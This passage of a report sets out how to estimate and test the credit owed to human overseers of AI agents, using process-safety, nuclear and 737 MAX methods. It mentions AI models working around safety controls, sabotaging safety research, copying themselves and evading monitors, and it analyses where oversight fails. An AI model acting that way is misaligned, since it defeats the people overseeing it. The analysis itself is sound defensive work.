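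CME Group (2010) credited the five-second pause with leading to the recovery. CME had an interest in praising its own mechanism, and nobody can know what prices would have done without it. But a government advisory committee also thought it had worked well. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* adds that committee members worried five seconds might be too short after major news. The right length for a pause depends on what people need to find out before they resume.

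After the crash, the SEC worked with exchanges to limit how far a stock's price could move before trading in it paused. The drawbacks of such halts became clear on 24 August 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 halts that day. Of these, 1,058 affected just 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds that people buy and sell like shares), an average of more than three halts each.

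Other safeguards had helped cause these halts. Precautions against a crash had delayed the start of trading at the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half of the shares that the funds held. Fund prices fell rapidly and set off the halts. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the SEC found trading rules and opening procedures had made the situation worse. A company that gives its AI agents several automatic limits should test those limits together, because another agent may treat one agent's pause as a fault.

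Order limits act earlier than halts because they block a trade before it reaches the market. The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have such limits when Knight failed. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions appeared, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight's positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a working $2 million limit would have stopped the orders within a second, and a $100 million limit would have stopped them in about 40 seconds. If losses had risen in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million with the $100 million limit, instead of $460 million.

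A simpler check would have compared what went into the router with what came out. The 212 customer orders led to about 19,000 trades each. An AI company could use the same kind of check to stop an agent that was asked to refund one customer and has begun refunding hundreds.

### Automatic limits for AI agents

A company can build similar mechanisms around its AI agents. The settings below are invented.

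| Mechanism | Example | Cost in speed | Likely false stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | $500 a day per agent | Large purchases wait for approval | A legitimate bulk order |
| Rate or total limit | 5 deletions a minute, 50 a day | Large clean-ups take much longer | A planned move to a new database |
| Staged release | 1 percent of customers for the first hour | Most customers get repairs later | An unrelated fault in the first group |
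| Delay before an irreversible step | Deletions wait 24 hours | Later work that depends on the deletion must wait | Someone cancels a correct deletion |
| Automatic suspension | The agent pauses if nobody answers an alert in 10 minutes | Work stops when staff are away | An unanswered false alarm |

A rate limit reduces the harm done while a person is responding. If the agent in the earlier database example deletes 60 accounts a minute, it will delete 780 before the overseer stops it after 13 minutes. At 5 a minute, it will delete 65. A total limit of 50 deletions is stronger because it holds even if the overseer never responds. Both limits also restrict legitimate work. An agent with a legitimate list of 10,000 accounts to delete would need more than 33 hours at 5 a minute, and the total limit would stop it within ten minutes.

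Limits must apply to all copies of an agent together, since 20 copies with a limit of 50 each could delete 1,000 accounts. The agent must also lack the permissions needed to raise its own limit or reach the data another way.

After its outage, CrowdStrike promised to release this type of update in stages, starting with a small group of computers. If the faulty update had gone to 1 percent of the 8.5 million computers and the company had noticed the crashes before continuing, 85,000 would have failed. But CrowdStrike designed these updates to respond quickly to new attacks, and each hour of delay leaves most customers without the new protection. A staged release catches only the harm that appears while the company is waiting, so a hidden weakness that an agent has written into code could pass through every stage.

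The effect of a delay depends on what happens when nobody responds. If a deletion goes ahead after 24 hours unless someone cancels it, the safeguard still depends on a person noticing. Requiring confirmation instead means that nothing is deleted if nobody responds. Automatic suspension works the same way, like a car that stops when its driver doesn't answer.

Suspending agents when alerts go unanswered can cause many needless stops. Suppose a company's monitor raises 200 false alerts a day and one real alert a week, and staff answer 90 percent of all alerts within the 10-minute limit. The unanswered false alerts will suspend 20 agents a day, while a real alert will go unanswered about once every ten weeks. The company will therefore have about 1,400 needless stops for each failure that suspension catches. At $20 a stop, that comes to $28,000, which may be worth paying to save a customer database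 but not to prevent a misfiled report. The company might therefore reserve automatic suspension for agents that can do serious damage.

To decide whether the person or the mechanism deserves the credit, an assessor can ask what would happen if nobody responded. If a spending limit would still stop the agent, the limit deserves the credit, and the company should support that claim with tests of the limit. People set the limit, but they did so as designers, before anything went wrong. Crediting the overseer as well would count the same stop twice. The overseer earns separate credit only for preventing harm that the mechanism would have allowed, for example by stopping the agent after its third wrong deletion when the mechanism would have stopped it after its fiftieth.

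### When stopping is itself dangerous

One objection to all these mechanisms is that stopping an agent midway can do harm. An agent stopped while moving customer records between databases may leave half of them in each. Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its router stopped. A car that halts in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and the UN rule requires only the "greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances". During drafting of the 2026 driverless rules, an amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in part of one table. The newer phrase makes it clearer that some danger may remain.

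For much digital work, designers can create a safe state in advance. Database software can group changes so that all take effect or none do. An agent can finish a short step before pausing if the step can't do serious harm, and it can avoid starting a step that it can't safely interrupt. Similarly, under the UN rule, a car should aim not to begin an ordinary lane change if it detects that it will have to prompt the driver to take over partway through. After an automatic suspension, no agent should be able to restart the work without a person.

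Some AI systems have no safe state to stop in. If an AI system dispatches ambulances, people may die while it is off. The company then needs a fallback, such as a simpler program or a staffed desk, and needs to test it at full load. If the AI system handles 300 calls an hour and the desk can handle 60, pressing stop leaves 240 callers an hour without help. An overseer who knows this will hesitate to press it, and the stop control should not count as a safeguard until the fallback can handle the full load.

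Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has adopted the proposed delay to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include letting overseers halt a system in a safe state. They argue that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to agents, which companies build to work largely without people. To meet the safe-halt requirement for a system like the ambulance dispatcher, the provider would arguably have to supply both a stop button and something that keeps answering calls after the system stops.

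## Calculating the credit and reducing it as AI gets faster and more capable

To stop an AI system's mistake, an overseer must examine the action, notice that something is wrong, judge correctly that it needs stopping, respond in time and use an override that works. If any one of these fails, the harm goes ahead. The chance of a successful intervention is therefore a product of five probabilities:

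P(success) = coverage × noticing × judging × in time × override

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. "Judging", for example, is the chance that an overseer who has examined the action and noticed something odd will reach the right conclusion. The probability of failure on demand is 1 − P(success), and the risk-reduction factor is 1 / (1 − P(success)).

A factor of 10, the usual credit for an operator in a chemical plant, requires the probabilities of the five conditions to multiply to at least 0.9. If each condition holds 90 percent of the time, the product is only 0.59 and the factor is 2.4. To reach 0.9, each condition would have to hold about 98 percent of the time. If an overseer judges only half of the failures correctly, the factor can't exceed 2, even if the other four conditions always hold.

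The NRC uses the same structure in IDHEAS-ECA, its 2022 method for estimating human error in nuclear plants. Analysts estimate Pc, the chance that a crew makes a mistake when it has enough time, and Pt, the chance that the response takes longer than the time available. The overall chance of failure is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). The formula for AI adds a term for coverage because an agent may act where nobody is looking. It also has separate terms for noticing and judging because AI progress affects them differently.

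### Why the probabilities must be conditional

An assessor can't take the best figure for each condition, because improving one condition can make another worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a tool can be less safe if it refers more of a coding agent's actions to a reviewer who tires. Suppose a reviewer who sees half of the actions notices 90 percent of the failures among them, while a reviewer who sees every action notices only 40 percent. Full coverage then lowers the share of all failures noticed from 45 percent to 40. An assessor who combined full coverage with the 90 percent rate would credit the reviewer with noticing 90 percent of all failures, when the correct figure is 40.

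Speed and accuracy can conflict too. In a test by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they dealt with a silent defect as on tasks where they missed it. If a company pools the times from all its reviews, quick wrong approvals will make its reviewers look faster than they are. The assessor needs the times from reviews that reached the right answer.

The opposite mistake is to count one problem twice. If a company already counts a failure noticed too late as a miss, its figure for noticing failures includes some of the delay, and the time condition should cover only the rest of the response. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) give nuclear analysts similar advice in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*. If a task takes a long time because it is complex, the analyst should penalise either the complexity or the shortage of time, but not both unless each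 is a separate problem.

### The same overseer with a faster agent

The following example uses invented values. An overseer examines 100 percent of consequential actions, notices 90 percent of failures, judges 95 percent of those correctly and has an override that works 99 percent of the time. These four values multiply to 0.846. The time needed is log-normal, with a median of 5 minutes and a logarithmic spread of 0.8. The 90 percent includes failures noticed too late, because the time condition accounts for lateness.

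| Time available | Chance of responding in time | P(success) | Risk-reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 99.9% | 0.85 | 6.5 |
| 6 minutes | 59% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 minutes (36 seconds) | 0.4% | 0.003 | 1.0 |

When the overseer has an hour to intervene, lateness hardly reduces the factor, and more time would not raise it above 6.5. If the agent does the same damage ten times as fast, the overseer loses most of the credit. If it becomes ten times faster again, the overseer earns almost none. The overseer's attention and skill are the same in the last row as in the first.

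The assumed times affect the result most when the deadline is close to the typical response time. For control room actions, the NRC suggests a spread of 0.28, which would raise the six-minute factor to 2.7 and leave the other two almost unchanged. It warns that this spread may be too optimistic even for plant staff working outside the control room, so an assessor should not use it for AI reviewers. If correct reviews took a median of 8 minutes instead of 5, the six-minute factor would fall to 1.4.

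As agents become more capable, coverage also tends to fall because they do more work, and judging tends to get worse because their remaining mistakes are harder to recognise. The next table shows the risk-reduction factor, keeping the hour-long deadline and the other values from the example.

| Coverage | Judges 95% correctly | Judges 70% correctly | Judges 50% correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
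| 50% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

If coverage falls to half, a company gains little by hiring better reviewers. Raising the share of correct judgements from 50 to 95 percent improves the factor only from 1.3 to 1.7, compared with 1.8 to 6.5 at full coverage.

### More actions mean more harm

Even if the credit stays the same, total harm rises when an agent does more. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 consequential actions a week and one in a thousand would be harmful.

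| | Harmful actions attempted | Factor | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions a week | 10 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 actions a week | 100 | 6.5 | 15 |
| 100,000 actions, with 6 minutes to respond | 100 | 2.0 | 50 |

In the last row the company has ten times as many actions and about a third of the credit, so more than 30 times as many harmful actions get through. An assessor who looked only at the fall in the factor would miss most of this increase. The problem remains even when misbehaviour is very rare. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, or started other agents with permission checks disabled, in less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, but a rate of 0.01 percent would still mean 100 cases per million completions.

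To keep the weekly number at 1.5 while the agent does ten times as much, the company would need a factor of 65. A chemical plant is not allowed to claim a factor that high for an operator, but it can for some physical designs. Bridges and colleagues allow a factor of 100 for a captive key, which they say costs $500 to $1,000. An operator can remove the key only after putting one valve in a safe position, and the key then unlocks the next valve. The equivalent for an AI agent might be a permission that the database grants only after another system has confirmed a working backup. This would prevent the mistake however fast the agent works and whether or not anyone is watching.

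### How process engineers estimate the same chance

Process engineers can also calculate an operator's failure probability from working conditions. Bridges and colleagues start with 0.0008, which they treat as the lowest human error rate possible. They multiply it by a practice factor and then by a number for each condition that makes the task harder or easier. If an operator practises the response, or carries it out for real, *n* times a year, the practice factor is

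(250 / *n*)^0.6 + 0.4 × (*n* / 1000)²

For one practice a year, this comes to about 27.5, and the estimated failure probability is 0.0008 × 27.5 = 0.022. The operator qualifies for the standard credit, which requires a failure probability of 0.1 or lower. The table shows how a single change in conditions would affect that estimate.

| Condition | Multiplier | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious diagnosis | 0.2 | 0.004 |
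| Slight fatigue | 2 | 0.04 |
| Coordinated response without rules for spoken communication | 3 | 0.07 |
| Dull task needing full attention for over 45 minutes | 5 | 0.11 |
| Barely adequate time (about two-thirds of the usual time) | 10 | 0.22 |
| Missing or misleading controls | 20 | 0.44 |
| Inadequate time | none | 1 |

Any multiplier above about 4.6 takes the operator past the limit, so either barely adequate time or a dull task is enough to remove the credit. Approving an agent's requests all afternoon is a good example of a dull task, and a process engineer using these numbers would give the person doing it no credit.

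Ordinary problems can add up to the same result. Bridges and colleagues describe slight fatigue and the lack of communication rules as normal for the industry, and together they raise the estimate to 0.13. A second practice each year would bring it back down to 0.087. Poor procedures are normal too, according to the same table, and have a multiplier of 20. With all three problems the calculation gives 2.6, which can't be a probability. SPAR-H, the older NRC method from which Bridges and colleagues adapted their multipliers, has a correction for such cases. For an estimate *p* and a combined multiplier *m*, it is

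*p* × *m* / (*p* × (*m* − 1) + 1)

This gives 0.73, so the operator would fail nearly three times in four.

The starting figure of 0.022 may be too low. Bridges and colleagues state elsewhere in the same paper that even with excellent working conditions, people fail to diagnose and respond to a critical alarm about one time in ten, or slightly less often. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) puts the best case at about 0.05, normally rounded up to 0.1. The cap keeps the analyst from relying too much on a favourable calculation.

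SPAR-H can also give too much credit when time is short. Whaley and colleagues treat the available time as nominal, with no penalty, if it is slightly more than the time required. An overseer who typically needs 5 minutes and has 6 would probably fall into this category, yet 41 percent of responses would be late under the log-normal assumption. The NRC's newer method avoids this problem by comparing the distributions of time available and time required. Hunter, Pan and colleagues report that the agency is exploring a move from SPAR-H to this method for assessing events and degraded conditions at plants. Comparing distributions is the better choice for an AI agent whose speed changes with each version.

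### Several chances to catch a slow threat

Some threats give overseers more than one chance. A model that wanted to weaken a company's safety research might have to tamper with many experiments, and repeated attempts are the first link in Anthropic's chain of claims about reversible harms. If staff have an independent 10 percent chance of catching each of 20 attempts, the chance that they catch at least one is

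1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

The risk-reduction factor is about 8, although the staff miss nine attempts in ten.

The calculation fails if staff miss the attempts for the same reason. In each row of the table below, staff catch 10 percent of all attempts on average, and each threat involves 20 attempts.

| How the attempts are related | Chance of catching at least one | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 10% chance | 88% | 8.2 |
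| Half of the threats are invisible to staff, who catch 20% of attempts in the other half | 49% | 2.0 |
| Staff who miss one attempt miss them all | 10% | 1.1 |

A company's records of individual attempts could look the same in all three cases. More attempts would help in the first row, but in the second they could never raise the chance above 50 percent. A factor of 10 requires that at most one threat in ten lie in a blind spot, no matter how often the model tries.

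Whaley and colleagues trace such shared failures to a persistent mistaken belief. An overseer who has decided that an agent's strange database queries are routine maintenance will probably interpret the next 19 the same way. New information can correct the belief, for instance if a database administrator who knows the maintenance schedule sees the same queries, but another person with the same information may not help. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to treat a second checker who looks over the operator's shoulder as at least moderately dependent, and any further checkers as highly dependent, unless there is a compelling reason not to.

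Bridges and Clark are stricter about colleagues. They don't count anyone in a workgroup, including supervisors, as a safeguard against a failure caused by another member, because people who work together soon come to trust each other. They normally make an exception if the second response happens in a different place or after enough time, or if the alarm keeps repeating. An AI company could use the same exceptions, so that a weekly audit by another department would count as a further chance to catch a failure, but five teammates reading the same summary would not.

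The NRC goes further and warns that no truly independent opportunities to correct an error exist. It allows analysts to credit a second chance only if:

- the crew can still go back and do the failed step correctly;
- something shows that the step went wrong;
- a crew member has the job of looking for that sign; and
- enough time remains.

Repeated chances to catch a threat can also produce implausibly low estimates of failure. Twenty independent reviews that each catch half of the threats would together miss about one in a million. Whaley and colleagues suggest that no estimate for a single human error should go below one in 100,000, because at that level causes the analyst left out, such as a heart attack, start to matter. They note that the operators at Three Mile Island had many hours and still made mistakes.

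A chance to catch an attempt counts only if it comes before the harm is irreversible. If staff have a 10 percent chance of catching each attempt, they will miss nine on average before catching one, so the company must be able to undo all nine. If staff check the logs once a day and an agent makes all 20 attempts within an hour, they will all be over before anyone looks. In its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) found its evidence more reassuring about extended harms that have to evade detection than about single actions. An assessor should likewise give credit for repeated chances when the harm is extended, and calculate one-off harms with a single chance.

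### Choosing full, partial or zero credit

The process industry credits an operator with reducing risk by a factor of 10 or not at all. That rule works for a plant that can usually install another safeguard, and it prevents arguments about small differences. For AI, a middle category is useful because a measured factor of 3 or 4 is a real benefit that many companies could achieve. The lower limit in the table is a judgement, made because the inputs are rarely good enough to tell a factor of 1.5 from no protection.

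| | Full credit: factor of 10 | Partial credit: calculated factor | Zero credit: factor of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of failure | Named in advance, with a written response | Named in advance, but the overseer must work out the details | New, with no alarm or written response |
| Coverage | Overseers examine nearly every relevant action | Overseers examine a known share | Nobody knows the share |
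| Noticing and judging | Overseers reject nearly all failures of this kind | They reject a measured share | They have only the agent's own account |
| Time | Nearly every response is early enough | Most responses are early enough | The typical response is too late |
| Override | Works without the agent's cooperation | Works for some of the agent's actions | Depends on the agent obeying |
| Product of the five conditions | At least 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Below 0.5 |

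Full credit requires every answer to be in the full column, and any answer in the zero column removes the credit. If the calculation gives a factor above 10, the assessor should use 10.

An overseer who learns of an action only after it has done irreversible harm also gets zero credit. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this "notification rather than control", even if the agent presents it as a request for approval. For the override row, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether an overseer is able to act from whether a workable intervention exists. An employee may have full authority to recall a leaked document but no way to do it.

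Under these rules, the overseer who had 12 minutes to save a database but needed 13 gets no credit for that failure. If a company makes the agent wait for approval before each payment, a late review can no longer cause the harm, and the values in the worked example would justify a factor of 6.5. The six-minute case is on the border between partial and zero credit, and it gets zero if correct reviews take longer than the average review.

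The assessor should fill in the table separately for each failure, because an average would hide the weak cases. In a verbal rating scheme, partial credit may not change the rating, since halving a risk will often leave it in the same category.

### If the inputs are guesses

Multiplying five uncertain numbers produces an answer that looks more exact than it is. Older methods have the same weakness. Boring and Blackman (2007) noted in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* that the method's own documents did not clearly explain where its multipliers came from, although industry and regulators used it widely.

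The estimated chance that a crew acts too late can depend heavily on the assumed distribution of times. In an example from the NRC, a crew typically needs 20 minutes and typically has 30. If both times are log-normal, the crew is late about 0.3 percent of the time. If the time available instead follows a Weibull distribution, the figure is 2.5 percent. If the analyst treats the 30 minutes as a fixed deadline, the figure drops to 0.013 percent, less than a twentieth of the log-normal estimate. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) likewise warns that single values can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and plant conditions.

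People may not even agree on which judgements are correct. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports that people who labelled 125 actions by a coding agent agreed only moderately about which were risky. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company therefore has to decide what counts as a failure before it can estimate how many failures its reviewers reject.

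Rough inputs can still rule out a claim. Suppose an assessor believes only that an overseer notices between 60 and 90 percent of failures and judges between 50 and 95 percent of them correctly. With full coverage, an hour to respond and the same override, the factor lies between 1.4 and 6.5, so a claimed factor of 10 is too high. A cautious assessor would use the lower end, which gives zero credit until the company narrows the range. Saying only that human review makes harm "unlikely" relies on the same guesses but leaves them unstated, so no one can check them.

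Companies can also improve how they ask experts for estimates. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a structured discussion about how to estimate the time required and the time available in nuclear plants. Four NRC specialists and two from industry took part in the two-and-a-half-hour workshop. The guidance requires experts to disclose conflicts of interest, speak for themselves instead of their employers and record their reasoning. An AI company could follow it at little expense, and should include people outside the team that wants to deploy the agent. But the workshop discussed methods rather than numerical values, so it offers no evidence that such experts estimate accurately. The instructors and operators whom Weston and colleagues consulted in the 1980s gave inaccurate estimates.

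### Whether zero credit discourages oversight

If human review earns nothing in the risk rating, managers may wonder, with some reason, why they should pay for it. A company that raises its success rate from 20 to 60 percent halves the number of failures that get through, but an all-or-nothing rule would give it no credit. Partial credit recognizes the improvement, because the factor rises from 1.25, which counts as zero, to 2.5.

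Below the threshold, the company still has reasons to keep its overseers. Zero credit means only that it can't use them to justify leaving out another safeguard. British reactor operators may still start safety systems by hand during the half hour for which they get no credit. A programmer who catches one dangerous command in ten prevents damage, but the company should set the agent's permissions as if nobody were checking its commands.

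An assessor can make a credit of zero more useful by publishing the five values behind it. In the 36-second case, managers would see that training reviewers would not help and that the agent needs to wait for approval. Giving unearned credit would be worse for oversight in the long run, because a company that already has the credit has little reason to improve.

### How far better tools can raise the credit

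Better tools can help if they improve the condition that limits the result. In the worked example, a tool that raises an overseer's correct judgements from 50 to 95 percent increases the factor from 1.8 to 6.5 with an hour available, from 1.4 to 2.0 with six minutes, and not at all with 36 seconds. Adding a tool that halves the typical response time to 2.5 minutes would do more in the six-minute case, raising the factor from 2.0 to 3.7. If the agent then becomes twice as fast, the factor returns to 2.0.

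Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that a better design can also direct people to the decisions that could have the greatest impact, which raises coverage of serious actions. The amount of review a system needs is hard to predict from its accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's, about a quarter less.

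According to the same paper, Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers missed silent defects because they habitually ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that could reveal a particular fault. This suggests that a reviewing tool might generate a test for each written requirement, so that a reviewer sees which one the code breaks, which would be more useful than another overall verdict.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that gains from automation may not last, because overseeing a capable system wears down the abilities needed to oversee it. It recommends designing agents around human limits from the start and measuring how well oversight works in use. The evidence on lost skills is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies show, but an assessor should not assume that a tool's early benefit will last. The credit should rise when the company's own reviewers stop more failures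 with the tool, and fall again if a faster or more capable agent cancels the improvement.

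## Testing the credit and deciding when it expires

Boeing relied on pilots to stop a software failure in its 737 MAX airliner and tested this assumption in a simulator. But the test left out much of what a crew would see and hear in a real failure. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

### What Boeing assumed and what it tested

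The software, MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser on the tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The sensor was wrong on both flights. On the Indonesian flight, operated by Lion Air, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the credit for pilot intervention to guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). That guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that a pilot "will take immediate action" to relieve an unexpected force on the controls. Boeing also assumed that crews would readily recognise an unwanted movement and follow a memorised procedure to end it. It made these assumptions for all its models.

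Aircraft makers class a dangerous failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classed unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning the activation might add to the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the company would have had to ensure that no single faulty component could cause it. MCAS instead took its reading from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

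To check the class, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as far and as fast as MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column get heavier. Boeing did not simulate a cause for the movement, because it wanted to know how pilots would respond whatever the cause. But a false sensor reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the written assessment considered how these signals together would affect a pilot's choice of procedure.

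Three crews faced the real combination. On the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the accident, the crew countered several nose-down movements, then switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The crew on the accident flight repeatedly countered the movements but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew appear to have used the correct switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was working again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. A test that ended when the crew reached the switches would have counted their response as a success.

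The assumed reaction time was four seconds, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. A joint review by aviation authorities found no studies to support the FAA's figures for how fast pilots react. Boeing also had evidence against those figures from simulator sessions in 2012, in which one test pilot reacted in about four seconds with a colleague's help, but another took more than ten and judged the outcome catastrophic.

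A Boeing engineer asked whether the company should raise the hazard class, since some pilots might be too slow. Boeing settled on "hazardous" for the tight turn it had tested, on the grounds that pilots would have training and work as a team. It then left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 mention the ten-second result, but the committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA. One slow pilot in a tight turn was a strong reason to test more pilots, though it doesn't establish how often crews would fail in normal flight.

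### What regulators have changed

The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop better ways to check assumptions about pilots. In August 2024 the FAA standardised its criteria for safety assessments, including those for flight controls, in *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the guidance for the new rule, asks manufacturers to verify that a system gives the warning they rely on, that crews will recognise it, and that crews can reasonably be expected to act in time. Manufacturers should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and should not use crew action as a substitute for sound design. If they can't validate a critical assumption, they should add a safety margin or show that the conclusion holds without that assumption.

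The new guidance is still generous in letting the manufacturer treat the crew's response as successful if the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a number on crew errors. Under the same conditions, analysts at a chemical plant would still assume that the operator fails one time in ten.

Other changes are taking longer. Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reported that the FAA aimed to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025. In October 2024, an FAA advisory subcommittee called for urgent research into alerts that direct a crew's attention, and expected the work to take several years. *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), from the manufacturers' association GAMA, deals with which pilots should take part in human factors tests.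 An AI company also has to choose who tests a monitoring tool, because the engineers who built it will probably use it better than the night-shift staff.

### How many drills are enough

Chemical plants can test the operator's response directly. In the card drills that Bridges and colleagues describe, supervisors chose operators at random on all shifts, usually with little warning. Operators failed if they didn't carry out the right action within the time limit. Each drill took less than 15 minutes. Staff resisted the drills at first but came to value the practice. Nobody failed in 98 drills covering 12 responses, though the drills didn't test whether operators would notice the alarm.

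The published results give an average failure probability of zero for every response. A short run of successes can't establish that. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A company can claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* once that chance falls to 5 percent, which requires

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 0.1 this comes to 28.4, so the company needs 29 trials without a failure. If it allows for some failures, it needs more trials:

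| Failure rate to support | Risk-reduction factor | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 20% | 5 | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The plants drilled no single response more than 12 times. Twelve trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 22 percent, and five rule out only those above 45 percent. The 98 clean drills together put the rate below about 3 percent. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the error rate to allow for the stress of a real alarm, which gives about 6 percent, still good enough for the standard credit.

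Combining the drills is reasonable only if operators handle all 12 alarms about equally well. If they failed 30 percent of the time on one alarm, there would still be a 17 percent chance that all five drills on it succeeded. Bridges and colleagues think that testing 5 to 10 percent of operator-alarm combinations may be enough, because every response in the drills succeeded. With so few trials per alarm, those successes are weak evidence that operators handle the alarms equally well.

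The same arithmetic shows how little support the FAA had for its risk estimate after the Lion Air crash. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the agency assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. Even on that assumption, it predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed MCAS. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. To support the one-in-100 figure, the FAA would have had to test 299 crews in a realistic simulation without a single failure.

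Good overseers also often fail short tests. Someone who misses 5 percent of errors, half the rate the standard credit allows, has only a 23 percent chance of getting through 29 trials without a miss. If the test allows two misses in 61 trials, the chance of passing rises to 41 percent.

The company should fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose it plans 29, records one miss and then adds 17 to reach 46. An overseer who fails one time in ten would have about a 7 percent chance of passing, instead of 5 percent.

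### Planting errors among an agent's actions

An AI company can run an equivalent test by planting errors, such as a payment to the wrong supplier or a command that deletes live records, among its agents' real actions. The test software must block each planted action after the review, or direct it at a copy of the data, so that an error the reviewer misses does no harm. Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not when or where.

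Several details determine whether the result means anything:

- **Place:** The company should plant errors among all consequential actions, including those that nobody normally reviews. If it plants them only in the approval queue, it won't learn about gaps in coverage.
- **Type:** The errors should resemble those the current model makes, including ones that only an outside audit found, because the errors that remain in a better model tend to be harder to spot.
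- **Surroundings:** Each error should come with whatever would accompany it in reality, such as a confident summary from the agent, passing automatic checks or a burst of unrelated alerts. Boeing's simulator tests lacked this.
- **Load:** Reviewers should have their usual number of requests, on every shift.
- **Timing:** The clock should run from the first sign a person could see until the agent's last harmful action would have stopped. A late stop is a failure.

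The company also needs to record how many legitimate actions the reviewers reject. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

Suppose a company plants 60 errors, with these invented results:

| Stage | Errors still on course to be stopped |
|---|---|
| Planted | 60 |
| Examined by a reviewer | 55 |
| Rejected by the reviewer | 51 |
| Stopped in time | 48 |

Twelve of the 60 errors, or 20 percent, got through, which suggests a risk-reduction factor of 5. With only 60 trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 30 percent, so a factor of 3.3 is safer to claim. The test measures all five conditions for a successful intervention together, so nobody has to estimate each one and multiply them. The table also shows the company where to improve. Five errors never reached a reviewer, four got past a reviewer, and three were stopped too late.

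A larger test can take so long that its result is no longer useful. If the company plants three errors a day among the 1,920 requests that the ten reviewers can handle in eight hours, it needs ten working days to plant 29 errors and 100 to plant 299. By the end of the longer test, it may well have replaced the model. This is a practical reason to limit human credit to a factor of 10, even where the reviewers might deserve more.

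Planting errors more often would shorten the test but distort it, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Three a day is one in every 640 requests, which may already be far more frequent than real failures of the same kind. The measured catch rate therefore probably overstates how often people would catch a failure that happens once a year. A company can partly solve this by planting errors permanently, so that the extra alertness becomes part of the safeguard. The credit should end if the company stops planting them.

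### Failures that the test misses

A company can plant only the failures that somebody has thought of. Boeing's engineers had thought of an unwanted MCAS movement, but their test didn't include the false sensor reading that caused it. People outside the team that runs the agents should therefore choose some of the planted errors. METR found new weaknesses this way when it attacked Anthropic's monitoring. An assessor should still give credit only for the kinds of failure tested. Twenty-nine rejected payments are no evidence that reviewers would notice an agent copying itself to another computer.

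Real failures also test the credit. If a customer complaint or a later audit reveals that a reviewer approved a harmful action, the company should count it as a miss. That miss may be the only evidence about a kind of failure that nobody planted as a test.

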